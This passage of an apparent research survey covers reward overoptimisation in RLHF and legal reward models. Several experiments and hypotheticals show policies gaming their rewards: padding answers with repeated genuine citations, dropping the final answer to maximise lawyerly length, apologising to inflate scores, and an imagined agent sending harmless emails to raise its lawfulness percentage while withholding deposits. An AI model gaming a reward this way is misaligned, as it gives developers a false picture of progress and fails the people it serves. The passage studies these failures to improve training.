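Eisenstein and colleagues got better results from ensembles whose reward models were built on separately pretrained language models than from ensembles whose members differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. Coste and colleagues used the second kind, which takes less compute to train. Their five reward models shared one pretrained model and one set of comparisons, and differed only in the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. Their large gains are still compatible with Eisenstein and colleagues' result, since an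 ensemble can beat a single reward model by 30% without removing every shared error.

Ensembles also take extra memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes AdvPO, which instead estimates uncertainty from a single reward model. AdvPO uses the reward model's last internal layer and needs the comparisons used to train the model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to best-of-n sampling and proves that this improves on ordinary best-of-n, but only in a deliberately simplified setting that the paper describes as an unrealistic model of language.

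### Does caution backfire?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that conservative training can make reward hacking worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter policy with DPO at three penalty strengths, then trained each version further against an ensemble of three small reward models. They used school mathematics problems with known answers to measure true reward. They measured hacking as the total area over which the normalised proxy reward exceeds the normalised true reward. This area rose from 31.1 at the weakest penalty to 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at the strongest.

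This is weak evidence. Three values fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, so three runs can't support the reported significance level. The gap was also negative for most of training, meaning the normalised true reward was ahead of the proxy, and the measure ignores those stretches. In the run with the weakest penalty, the gap swung to about −3 million, probably because the normalisation divides by the starting reward and produces extreme values if the first batch contains no correct answers. The measure would show almost no hacking in such a run, whatever the policy did.

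The mechanism Sahoo and colleagues propose is that a strong penalty makes the policy's answers less varied, but their own proof shows the opposite relationship, and the measured variety was nearly the same in all three versions. They also made the second-stage penalty proportional to the first-stage one, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Their broader point is plausible, since a policy close to its reference policy may still produce answers that a new reward model scores badly, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

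### Collecting fresh judgements

Penalties and ensembles work around a reward model whose training data no longer resemble the policy's answers. The direct remedy is to have judges compare the policy's current answers, train a new reward model on the results and continue. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning law to predict the benefit. Suppose the policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. One round gains

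$$\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right)$$

Since $\log(d/k) = \log d - \log k$, adding up the $k$ rounds gives

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

The extra gain over a single round is $\beta d \log k$, so it is larger when the policy moves further and when the reward model is more exploitable. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. By the same calculation that located the original peak, $k$ rounds multiply both the peak distance and the peak gain by $k$. The table again uses the illustrative values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$.

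| Rounds | Gold gain at d = 2.72 (7.4 nats) | Distance at the peak | Gold gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 2.7 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 5.4 | 2.72 |
| 4 | 3.24 | 10.9 | 5.44 |
| 10 | 4.49 | 27.2 | 13.6 |

The formula assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that distances add up across rounds. Gao and colleagues based the second assumption on how KL divergence grew in their own runs, and they left both for later work to test. The first assumption seems optimistic, because a policy has fewer easy gains left as it improves, like the larger policy in their experiment.

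They also expect the law to fail when each round covers a very short distance, so the benefit can't keep growing with $k$. The ceiling $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ from the theory of data budgets roughly indicates where it stops. At 7.4 nats, a normally distributed gold reward can't rise by more than 3.8 standard deviations. In this example, the formula exceeds that limit at seven rounds, so it must overstate the gain by then.

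Fresh judgements also cost money. Keeping $\beta$ constant probably requires a similar amount of new data in each round, so ten rounds could cost ten times as much as one. If the developer instead splits a fixed budget across rounds, each new reward model learns from fewer comparisons. For example, 20,000 comparisons split over ten rounds would leave 2,000 for each, and Gao and colleagues' reward models barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000. Reusing earlier comparisons would help, though they describe answers that the policy may no longer give.

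New comparisons can also correct an existing reward instead of replacing it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* tests this in small simulated environments. In a traffic simulator, the researchers removed the reward for higher vehicle speed, the main measure of traffic flow, and the method repaired the reward after one round of comparisons. A hand-written reward missing one term is much easier to repair than a language model's reward model with unknown faults. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) remove known faults by editing the reward model's final layer, a method they tested partly on law and compliance.

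### Updating the reward model without new labels

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called R2M. To avoid the cost of labels, R2M updates the reward model at every training step without new human judgements. In the paper's example of overoptimisation, a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy began to apologise persistently, its reward inflated, and the training run collapsed.

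R2M gives the reward model access to the activations in the policy's last internal layer, which change as the policy changes. At each step, the policy writes a group of responses to each prompt. R2M treats the highest-scoring response as preferred to the lowest-scoring one and updates the reward model on that pair with the Bradley-Terry loss. A second loss term widens the differences between scores within a group. To save computation, R2M updates only the scoring layer and the component that reads the policy's activations.

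The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter policy on AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a language model compares each answer with a rival's.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 22.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, fixed reward model | 30.2% |
| Same, updating only the scoring layer | 31.8% |
| R2M with random noise in place of the policy's internal layer | 26.4% |
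| R2M | 38.2% |

On summaries of Reddit posts, R2M raised the win rate of a smaller policy from 75.3% to 81.6%. In the 8-billion-parameter setting, the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%, though an AI judge had labelled those comparisons. The result with noise suggests that the policy's internal layer carries useful information.

It's less clear that R2M would have fixed the apology problem. If the reward model overrates apologies, the highest-scoring response in a group is likely to contain one, and the loss then pushes its score further above the others. Any correction has to come indirectly, from information in the policy's internal layer. Huang and colleagues found that these internal layers differ between normal and overoptimised responses. The average similarity was 0.67 among overoptimised responses, 0.75 among normal ones and 0.45 between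 the two groups. But this difference doesn't show which group is better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that evaluators and policies that adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots.

Huang and colleagues also prove a smaller upper bound on the reward error for R2M than for a fixed reward model. The bounds only cover the worst case, so R2M's actual error could still be larger than the fixed model's. Their experiments compare final win rates and don't track a gold reward against KL divergence, so they show better policies but not how much of the gain comes from less overoptimisation.

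### Ignoring updates that depend on fragile scores

Ono and colleagues change how the policy learns from the reward model's scores, without changing the reward model itself. In many current training algorithms, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, and each response's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average score. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so an error that flips the sign trains the policy in the wrong direction.

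Their method, SignCert-PO, estimates how easily each sign could flip. The last step of a typical reward model multiplies a list of internal features, $h$, by a list of weights, $w$, and adds the results. The advantage of response $j$ is therefore $A_j = w \cdot (h_j - \bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the group's average feature list. Changing the weights by a vector of length $\epsilon$ can change the advantage by at most $\epsilon \lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert$. The smallest change that flips the sign is then

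$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}$$

The training update multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$. For example, two responses might both have an advantage of 0.5, with features at distances of 0.5 and 5 from the group average. Dividing the advantage by each distance gives $\Delta_j$ values of 1 and 0.1. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the multipliers are 0.8 and −1, so the update still favours the first response but discourages the second. The second response's features differ greatly from the average but raise its score only a little, so a slightly different reward model could have ranked it below average.

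The method sets $\epsilon$ from the data in each batch so that a chosen share of responses get a negative multiplier. In one set of experiments that share was 40%, which is a strong intervention. The table gives each policy's win rate against human-written reference answers, according to a gold model. BSPO changes how the reward model is trained.

| Task and policy | Before RL | Standard RL | Ensemble | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
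|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 40.4 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 78.3 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 50.0 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 63.1 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 43.8 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

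SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings, but the margin was often small. For the largest policy on each task, its lead over AdvPO was about one or two points, and its results varied by 0.8 and 3.4 points between random seeds. On the instruction-following task, standard reinforcement learning left both policies worse than before training.

Ono and colleagues' ensemble did worse than standard reinforcement learning on every summarisation task, which seems to contradict Coste and colleagues. Ono and colleagues used three smaller reward models so that their total size matched the other methods, whereas Coste and colleagues compared five models with a single model the same size as each of the five. An ensemble may therefore help when it adds to an existing reward model and hurt when it replaces a larger one. This can't be the whole explanation, since larger ensemble members didn't improve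 the result for the smallest policy.

SignCert-PO also reached a higher gold reward than standard training did at its best point, around 100 nats, so even perfect early stopping would not have matched it. Its advantage was greatest with the smallest dataset, 116,000 comparisons, and shrank as the data grew. The extra computation was negligible. However, the researchers chose every method's settings by its gold win rate, which a real developer can't do. SignCert-PO also still collapsed when the KL penalty was very weak.

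The method can detect only scores that a small change in the reward model would reverse. If a reward model consistently gives apologies much higher scores, an apologetic response has a large advantage and a large $\Delta_j$, so the update goes through almost unchanged. Ono and colleagues also note that a large error on one response shifts the group's average and can flip the signs of the other responses' advantages.

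### Which cause each method addresses

The methods deal with different sources of error, so a developer can often combine them, as Coste and colleagues did with an ensemble and a weak KL penalty.

| Method | Cause it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty or early stopping | The policy reaches answers that the reward model scores unreliably | Doesn't raise the peak, and the right limit is hard to find |
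| χ² penalty on states and actions | The same, including rare but enormous errors | Needs a proxy that tracks the target under the reference policy |
| Ensembles and pessimism | Errors peculiar to one reward model | Can't detect errors that all members share |
| Fresh comparisons | The reward model's data no longer match the policy's answers | Expensive, and relies on the same judges |
| R2M | The same, without new labels | Treats its own ranking as correct |
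| SignCert-PO | Updates that depend on fragile scores | Doesn't affect confident errors |

None of these methods corrects judgements that were wrong to begin with. In the earlier example, judges preferred answers that endorsed a tenant's false belief about deposits in 55% of comparisons, and optimisation with a penalty of strength 0.25 raised the share of such answers from 20% to 36%. An ensemble would not help, because every member would learn the same slight preference and their scores would agree. SignCert-PO might reduce the effect, since the preference is small, but it would also reduce the effect of a small correct preference.

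New comparisons would make this problem worse. If the same judges compare the new policy's answers and the developer trains again from that policy with the same penalty, the share rises to 55% after the second round and 74% after the third. Each new reward model accurately captures what the judges prefer, and each round moves the policy further towards those preferences. To reverse the trend, the developer would need judges who check the tenant's belief against the law.

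## Rewards for legal work and what optimising them has done

Developers can check legal answers against written rules and decided cases, which most preference data lack. Researchers have built legal rewards from court opinions, cases with known outcomes and comparisons of answers. In two experiments from 2026, policies trained on legal rewards scored much higher on those rewards without getting better at the legal task.

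### Turning court opinions into rewards

*Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) proposed taking rewards from judges' rulings instead of from annotators. The paper is about *fiduciary duty*, the legal obligation of someone who manages another person's affairs, such as a trustee, to act in that person's interest. Nay imagines a client who tells an AI adviser to maximise her expected wealth at retirement, and the adviser takes enormous risks. The next version is told to maximise her chance of a comfortable minimum, and it builds up assets that look valuable but that she can't sell without crashing their price. Nay proposes also instructing the adviser to serve as her fiduciary, because courts have already worked out much of what that duty forbids.

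To build a dataset, Nay started with more than 18,000 US court opinions from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty, and kept the 1,000 that discussed it most. An OpenAI language model then split each opinion into steps, each with a state of the world, an action and a "legal reward", which is the court's view of that action (positive, negative or unsure). For example, in one step of an opinion about M&T Bank's staff retirement plan, the bank adds six expensive, poorly performing funds from a company it had bought, and the legal reward is negative. After a quality filter, just over 500 opinions remained, with a median of seven steps each.

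Nay used these records only to test language models. The best model correctly predicted 78% of the verdicts, compared with about 50% from always giving the same answer. The models are long obsolete, and the test was partly circular because the best model had also written the records. Nay proposed "reinforcement learning with legal feedback" as a later step but didn't run it.

The records would need a lot of checking before anyone trained on them. Three of the six steps in the M&T example begin with "Plaintiffs allege", so some of the negative rewards may reflect claims the court had only allowed to proceed. Paralegals were still reviewing the data when Nay published. Court opinions also cover only conduct that somebody sued over, so a policy would learn little from them about ordinary lawful behaviour.

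### Cases with a known answer

A simpler reward checks the policy's answer against a label. *Context Reasoner* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of reward for three laws: the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR), the US law on medical privacy (HIPAA) and the EU AI Act. The policy reads a description of a case and decides whether the law prohibits the conduct, permits it or doesn't apply. The reward is 1 for the correct label and 0 for anything else. In one case, a customer had told a credit company to use their data only for managing their credit card, and the company sent them advertising anyway, so the correct label is "prohibited".

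The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,080 worked examples written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. This raised average accuracy on the three laws from 79.7% to 87.4%. PPO with the rule-based reward then raised it to 88.3%. The last column of the table is calculated from the percentages and the size of the test set, a fifth of 6,348 cases.

| Law | Before PPO | After PPO | Net change in correct cases |
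|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 91.7% | 92.2% | 3 more out of about 627 |
| HIPAA | 86.0% | 88.4% | 1 more out of 43 |
| EU AI Act | 84.3% | 84.3% | None out of 600 |

Reinforcement learning corrected a net four cases out of about 1,270, and one HIPAA case accounts for most of the rise in the average. PPO with a label-based reward did no visible harm in this experiment, but the result is very weak evidence that the reward helped.

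A fixed label is hard to exploit because the reward doesn't depend on a learned score. But a policy still earns the full reward if it reaches the correct label by bad reasoning. On the GDPR cases, a policy that always answered "prohibited" would be right 78% of the time. The paper's formula gives a reward of 1 when the question and the response together are "compliant", which in the experiment means that the response matches the label, not that the policy obeys the law. A policy trained this way could label the credit card case correctly and still send the advertisement if it ran the company's marketing.

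Writing a rule as code also takes more judgement than it seems to. Nay cites an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote a program to enforce simple speed limits. Given the same driving data, the programs differed significantly in how many citations they issued and for what.

### Choices that come before the reward

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists the decisions a developer has to make before an AI system can follow the law.

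| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | The place where the system or its servers operate, or where the developer, deployer or user is |
| Area of law | Private law, such as agency, tort and property, or public law, such as criminal, constitutional and international law |
| Interpretive method | The text, its original meaning or formal rules, or else the law's purpose or the lawmakers' intention |
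| Level of assurance | A high probability of compliance, or a formal guarantee |
| Enforcement | Technical measures or legal sanctions |

Each of the first three decisions can change which answer earns the reward. A tenant in one country might ask a chatbot hosted in another about a landlord who lives in a third. The chatbot could rely on contract law alone or also on consumer protection law. The governing statute might give the landlord 14 days to return the deposit after the tenant "leaves", but the tenant might move out and keep the keys for a week. A judge who follows the text closely might count from the day the tenant moved out, while one who looks at the statute's purpose might count from the return of the keys, because the landlord couldn't inspect the flat before then.

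Kolt and colleagues add that it isn't clear who should choose the jurisdiction, and they name legislators, courts, developers and users as candidates. They suggest that a system could work out the applicable law from location data, contracts and databases of local rules, though its actions may also affect people elsewhere.

In experiments, the dataset fixes most of these choices. Hu, Li and colleagues name one law in each question, so their policy never has to choose between laws, and they leave conflicts between the GDPR and the AI Act for later work. The choice of interpretive method is usually hidden, because it depends on what the judges had in mind when they labelled the answers.

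### Comparisons of legal answers

Reward models are usually built from comparisons between answers. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how well existing models predict these comparisons in law. It has 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks, which range from reciting a statute to predicting a criminal sentence and drafting an indictment, and every task has a reference answer.

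About 30 language models wrote the candidate answers. People with legal training wrote criteria for each task, and either a fixed rule or another language model scored each answer. The researchers paired two answers only if the winner's score was at least 10% higher than the loser's and in the top half of all scores. Five master's students in law then spent 560 hours checking the pairs, and the benchmark kept only those where the student agreed with the automatic ranking.

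This procedure removes pairs of answers with close scores. For sentencing tasks, an answer starts with 100 points and loses one for each month by which it misses the real sentence. If the real sentence was 24 months, predictions of 26 and 40 months score 98 and 84 and can form a pair. Predictions of 26 and 30 months score 98 and 94 and can't. During policy training, the reward model has to rank both kinds of pair, and close pairs probably become more common as the policy improves and its answers grow more alike.

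Two people independently judged each pair in a 5% sample and agreed 79% of the time, or 84% without ties. Agreement ranged from 65% on legal analysis to 96% on drafting. The high figure for drafting may be misleading, because the guidelines for those long documents let annotators read the automatic scorer's reasons. Jain and colleagues found that showing raters an AI's explanation made them rely on it too much.

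The best judge, Claude Opus 4.7, picked the preferred answer in 86.9% of pairs. This accuracy can exceed the 79% agreement between people because the benchmark excludes pairs on which the student and the automatic ranking disagreed. Every model tested was more accurate when given the reference answer.

| Judge | Without reference answer | With reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9% | 91.8% |
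| GPT-5.2 | 80.5% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 79.3% |

The reference answer helped Claude Opus 4.7 most on understanding documents, such as extracting a timeline of events from a case, where its accuracy rose from 81.4% to 90.1%. Accuracy rose almost as much on decisions such as sentencing, from 87.5% to 96.1%. On drafting it rose only from 82.7% to 85.5%, and two of the five judges tested did worse with the reference. A developer training a policy to give legal advice would usually have no reference answer for a new client's question.

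The preferred answers were also longer, averaging 643 compared with 482 for the rejected ones. The gap was small for questions about legal knowledge (450 and 436) and large for decisions (648 and 346). The longer answers may well have been better because their reasoning was fuller, but a reward model trained on pairs like these could still learn to reward length itself. The main results don't include a judge that always picks the longer answer, which would show how much of the accuracy length can explain.

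Training a dedicated legal reward model improved accuracy only slightly at best. The roughly 39,000 training pairs came from judicial exam questions and other legal data, with GPT-5.2 scoring the answers against references. An untrained 8-billion-parameter model judged 75.7% of the benchmark pairs correctly. Training it to output a score, as a conventional reward model does, lowered this to 73.0%, while training it to write out a verdict raised it to 79.0%. The untrained model beat both trained versions, at 82.3%, when it was given the reference answer.

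Skill at legal tasks didn't carry over to judging either. LegalOne-8B, a model built for law, scored 74.7% on the benchmark. *LegalOne* (2026) describes training it with rewards that first favour brief, precise answers and later mildly favour more detailed argument. That schedule is a sensible response to the length problem, since arguing a case takes more words than reciting a statute.

LegalRewardBench also tested whether better reward models lead to better answers. Ten reward models each picked the best of four answers from a small policy, on 50 questions from each of two other Chinese legal benchmarks. The average score was 51.0 without selection, 54.3 with the best reward model and 50.9 with the worst, and the ten models ranked in almost the same order as on LegalRewardBench. But best-of-4 sampling is very light optimisation, at most 0.64 nats of KL divergence, so the result doesn't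 show which reward model would stay reliable under heavy training. Raychev and colleagues found that accuracy on held-out pairs was a poor guide to that.

Other groups have trained on learned legal rewards. *LexReward* (2026) uses separate reward models to score an answer's style, its legal elements (parties, facts, statutes and decision) and its chain of reasoning. Reinforcement learning against each model improved the policy on the corresponding dimension, without reference answers. These gains are on the qualities the rewards targeted, so they don't rule out losses outside the three dimensions.

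*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) covers whether answers rest on sources and whether a model declines to answer when it should. Only language models judge its pairs of answers. In comparisons about completeness, the losing answer is short and incomplete rather than a bare "No." This makes the comparison less trivial, but the shorter answer probably still loses most of the time.

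### Rewarding the look of legal writing

Sahoo and Shenk tested an extreme case, a reward that measures only whether an answer looks like legal writing. They wrote a formula that counts an answer's citations ($c$), legal jargon ($l$) and words ($w$):

$$r = 1.0\,c + 0.7\,l + 0.3\,w$$

The formula converts each count to the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the reference policy's average, limited to 3 in either direction. The reward doesn't depend on whether the response contains an answer or whether that answer is correct.

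The policy was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Sahoo and Shenk trained it with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each response with others to the same prompt. The training questions came from 16 yes-or-no tasks in LegalBench, a legal reasoning benchmark, and covered topics such as hearsay, jurisdiction and judicial ethics. The researchers prompted the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". After 476 training steps, they tested it on 320 other questions.

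| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with an answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers, out of those answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Jargon terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

Accuracy fell on all 16 tasks and reached zero on nine. One question was about a contract clause that keeps the rest of an agreement in force if a court strikes out one part. Before training, the policy gave only the correct answer, but afterwards it wrote 203 words about the clause without answering the question.

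The fall in accuracy comes entirely from missing answers, which the test counts as wrong. When the trained policy did answer, it was right slightly more often than before, but that figure is based on only 35 answers, and on a separate set of 84 questions it got just one of five right. Before training, the policy was right only half the time on yes-or-no questions, so it also had little legal skill to lose.

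The length limit explains at least part of the collapse. Sahoo and Shenk cut off every response at 256 tokens, in training and in testing, but the formula kept rewarding extra length up to about 308 words, more than fit in 256 tokens. The average response grew from 136 tokens near the start to about 250 in the second half of training. Since the answer had to come last, the cut-off removed it. They say they can't tell whether the policy also came to avoid answering. Testing the trained policy with a higher limit would help settle this, but they left that for later work.

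They call the result the "Saul Goodman effect", after a television lawyer, and offer a proof that never answering is the "optimal response" to a reward like theirs. The proof supports a weaker claim, because without a length limit a long response scores the same whether or not it ends with an answer. Leaving the answer out earns more only under the limit, where the answer line takes up tokens that could earn more reward as ordinary text.

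Sahoo and Shenk compare their result with the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, but the two cases differ. Gao and colleagues' reward models tracked the gold reward at first, so light optimisation helped. In the legal experiment, the correlation between the formula and correctness stayed near zero throughout training, so there was no early phase in which optimising the formula helped. Accuracy on the 84 questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45.

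The KL divergence reported for those steps, 0.0009 to 0.007 nats, looks too small for such a fall. A divergence of $K$ nats can change the probability of any outcome by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$, which is about 6 percentage points at 0.007. The figures are probably averages per token, in which case 0.007 would come to about 1 nat over a response of 150 tokens.

The experiment used one model, one random seed and one set of weights, and the reward was a hand-written formula. A learned reward model reads the whole answer and would probably penalise a response that never answers the question, if its training comparisons included such responses. The result is best read as showing what happens when nothing in the reward depends on the answer, and the size of the collapse is weak evidence about RLHF with lawyers' comparisons.

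### Four diagnostic scores

Sahoo and Shenk also tried out four scores that might warn a developer of this kind of failure.

| Score | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence Theater Score | How lawyerly a response looks, from 0 to 1 | Rose from 0.84 to 0.98 |
| Citation Plausibility Rate | Share of citations with a believable form | All 12 extracted case names passed |
| Goodhart Divergence Metric | Correlation between the proxy reward and correctness | −0.02 at the end of training |
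| Regret Gap | Rise in the proxy reward that correctness doesn't match | 1.10 at the end of training |

The Confidence Theater Score failed outright. After training, almost every response scored near 0.99, whether it was right or wrong. The score uses the same three features as the reward, and its scaling makes length dominate, so one extra citation raises it only as much as 1.6 extra words do. A response of average length for the reference policy already scores about 0.9, so the score had little room to rise.

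The Citation Plausibility Rate checks whether a citation's volume, page and year are possible and whether each party's name has at least three letters, so an invented case passes easily. One extracted name, "Boxx v. Long", appeared five times across the responses, and another, "Bowers v. Hardy", resembles the real case Bowers v. Hardwick. Some of the odd names may come from the extraction tool, which keeps only one word for each party. "Shoe v. Washington", for example, is probably International Shoe v. Washington. Only a search in a case database could separate the real citations from the invented ones.

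The other two scores use correctness directly, so a developer can compute them only on questions with known answers. They give 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. On the 320 test questions, the average works out at 0.10 before training and 0.03 afterwards, a small change that hides the fact that the policy has almost stopped answering.

The Regret Gap also has a calibration problem. It subtracts the rise in correctness, multiplied by a constant, from the rise in the proxy reward. Sahoo and Shenk fit the constant on the first tenth of training, assuming the two move together then, but accuracy was already falling during those roughly 47 steps while the proxy reward rose. The gap of 1.10 therefore mostly reflects the proxy reward's increase. The share of responses that contain an answer would have been a better warning sign, since it fell from 90% to 11% and can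 be measured without knowing the correct answers.

Sahoo and Shenk suggest several repairs but didn't test them. One is a bonus for correct answers. A bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1 under their formula and the trained policy's responses average about 1.0, so the bonus would have to exceed roughly 2 for a short correct answer to outscore a long empty one. They also recommend asking for the answer first, capping the length reward below the token limit and counting only citations that a case database confirms.

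*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) describes rewards with some of these protections. One version gives 10 points if the policy predicts the court's final order correctly, and another scores its reasoning against a tree of the legal issues in the case. Both subtract 5 points for repetitive text or unprompted switches between languages. Training with the more detailed reward took 41.6 hours, compared with 18.6 for the other on the same hardware. A language model assigns both scores, so the policy can still exploit that model's mistakes.

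### Padding with genuine citations

Checking that citations are real stops a model from earning reward for invented ones, but gives it another way to exploit the reward. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on Chinese legal judgments. Its *primary rewards* measure what the final test measures, such as whether the policy names the correct statutes and charge. Six *auxiliary rewards* measure things that are expected to help, including output format, formal style and whether the cited statutes exist.

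One reward for legal work is the share of citations in the policy's reasoning that are genuine. A program compares each citation with a database of real statutes and counts it as genuine if the name, number and quoted text all match. A response with three genuine citations and two invented ones gets a reward of 0.6. If the policy includes each genuine citation four times, 12 of the 14 citations are genuine and the reward rises to 0.86, although the response still contains both invented citations and cites no additional statutes.

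To see whether a policy would do this, the researchers started two runs from the same model, both with the primary rewards and the citation reward. One run kept the citation reward on throughout, and the other used their method for switching it off. "Law score" in the table measures how well the policy applies the correct statutes to a case.

| Training | Citation reward | Citations per response | Mentions of each correct, relevant statute | Law score |
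|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.542 | 3.18 | 1.21 | 0.667 |
| Citation reward always on | 0.934 | 12.46 | 4.87 | 0.669 |
| Citation reward switched off when unhelpful | 0.761 | 4.27 | 1.48 | 0.681 |

With the reward always on, the policy made about four times as many citations, largely by repeating the same statutes, and its law score hardly changed. This padding can explain most of the rise in the reward, which would have reached about 0.88 if the policy had kept all its inventions and only added genuine citations. Some of the rise also came from inventing fewer statutes. Multiplying the averages gives a rough count of 1.5 invented citations per response before reinforcement learning and 0.8 after it.

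The law score stayed level, unlike the accuracy in Sahoo and Shenk's experiment, probably because the primary rewards remained active throughout the run. The repeated citations still waste readers' time and give developers a false impression of progress, since a dashboard would show the citation reward rising from 54% to 93%. Counting each statute only once would stop the repetition, but the policy could then list real statutes that are irrelevant to the case.

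### Retiring a reward when it stops helping

The method that limited the padding is called Lifecycle-Aware Backtrackable Policy Optimization (LABPO). It treats each auxiliary reward as useful for only part of the training:

1. Training starts with the primary rewards and one auxiliary reward.
2. At regular intervals, the developer tests the policy on a set of development questions with known answers and records the best score so far.
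3. If the best score has improved by less than a set amount over the last few tests, the auxiliary reward goes.
4. The policy returns to its best saved version from that period, and training continues with the next auxiliary reward.
5. After the last auxiliary reward, training continues on the primary rewards alone until they stop helping too.

This resembles the rule in EvalStop, which ends training after two consecutive falls in a test score, but LABPO changes the reward at that point and continues training. LABPO was compared with simpler set-ups on ChJGBench, a benchmark of 3,462 real Chinese cases.

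| Reinforcement learning after supervised training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7667 |
| Primary rewards only | 0.7684 |
| Primary rewards and all six auxiliary rewards together | 0.7671 |
| Auxiliary rewards one at a time, without returning to the best version | 0.7718 |
| Full method | 0.7786 |

Using six auxiliary rewards together did slightly worse than using none. The full method did best, but its lead over the primary rewards alone was only 0.010. In a separate test, changing the order of the auxiliary rewards moved the average by up to 0.006, so some of that lead may be chance. The citation experiment is stronger evidence for LABPO, which cut the padding and raised the law score there.

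LABPO does not check for padding directly. It drops a reward when the development score stalls, so a policy could keep padding as long as that score improved. It also needs development questions with known answers. Court records provide these for charges, fines and statutes, but a developer training a policy to advise tenants would have to pay lawyers to write them.

### Legal answers and lawful conduct

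These training experiments all score what a policy writes about the law, whether a yes or no, a label for somebody else's conduct or a prediction of a court's decision. They don't measure whether an AI agent obeys the law while it carries out a task. Kolt and colleagues write that, with few exceptions, current evaluations across the field also measure how well systems do legal work and don't test, for example, whether an agent avoids fraudulent claims when it produces advertisements.

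*Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an agent that searches legal sources. It tests the agent on legal question sets and a statute recitation task, so the reward and the results still concern answers rather than conduct. Nay's records come closer to conduct because they describe what trustees and companies did and how courts viewed it, but Nay did not train a policy on them.

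A policy can answer legal questions correctly and still act unlawfully. A letting agency's AI agent might state the correct deadline for returning a deposit every time a tenant asks, yet hold on to deposits for months because its reward is the agency's cash balance. A reward for lawful conduct would have to score a log of the agent's actions and omissions, and somebody would have to decide which law governed each one.

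Such a reward could have the same flaw as the citation reward. Suppose the agent's score is the percentage of its actions that are lawful, and 2 of its 10 actions are unlawful. If it then sends 90 harmless emails, its score rises from 80% to 98%, even though the tenants still don't have their deposits.

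## When the legal standard is disputed or changes

A reward for lawful conduct needs a label for every action, and lawyers who agree on the facts can still disagree about the label. Gold-model experiments avoid this problem because the gold reward is whatever the gold model outputs. For law, a developer has to define the gold reward before training starts and update it when legislatures amend statutes or courts overrule earlier decisions.

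### Four meanings of "lawful"

Legal theory and practice offer at least four candidates for the gold reward:

- The text. An action is lawful if the ordinary meaning of the words permits it.
- A prediction of the courts. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in *The Path of the Law* (1897) that the law consists of prophecies of what courts will in fact do.
- The best reading. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Law's Empire* (1986) that judges should look for the principles that best fit and justify past legal decisions. On this view, a rule's purpose matters as well as its wording.
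- Expert consensus. An action is lawful if most qualified lawyers would say so.

The deposit statute from the previous section shows how far these can diverge. It gives the landlord 14 days to return the deposit after the tenant "leaves". Suppose the tenant moves out on 1 June, hands back the keys on 8 June and attends a joint inspection on 12 June. The landlord repays the deposit on 24 June, and the contract ends on 30 June. Local courts have always counted from the end of the contract, but most lawyers in the field think those decisions are wrong and that the 14 days start at the inspection.

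| Gold reward | The 14 days start | Deadline | Repayment on 24 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Tenant moves out, 1 June | 15 June | Late |
| Prediction of the courts | Contract ends, 30 June | 14 July | On time |
| Best reading of the purpose | Landlord can inspect, 8 June | 22 June | Late |
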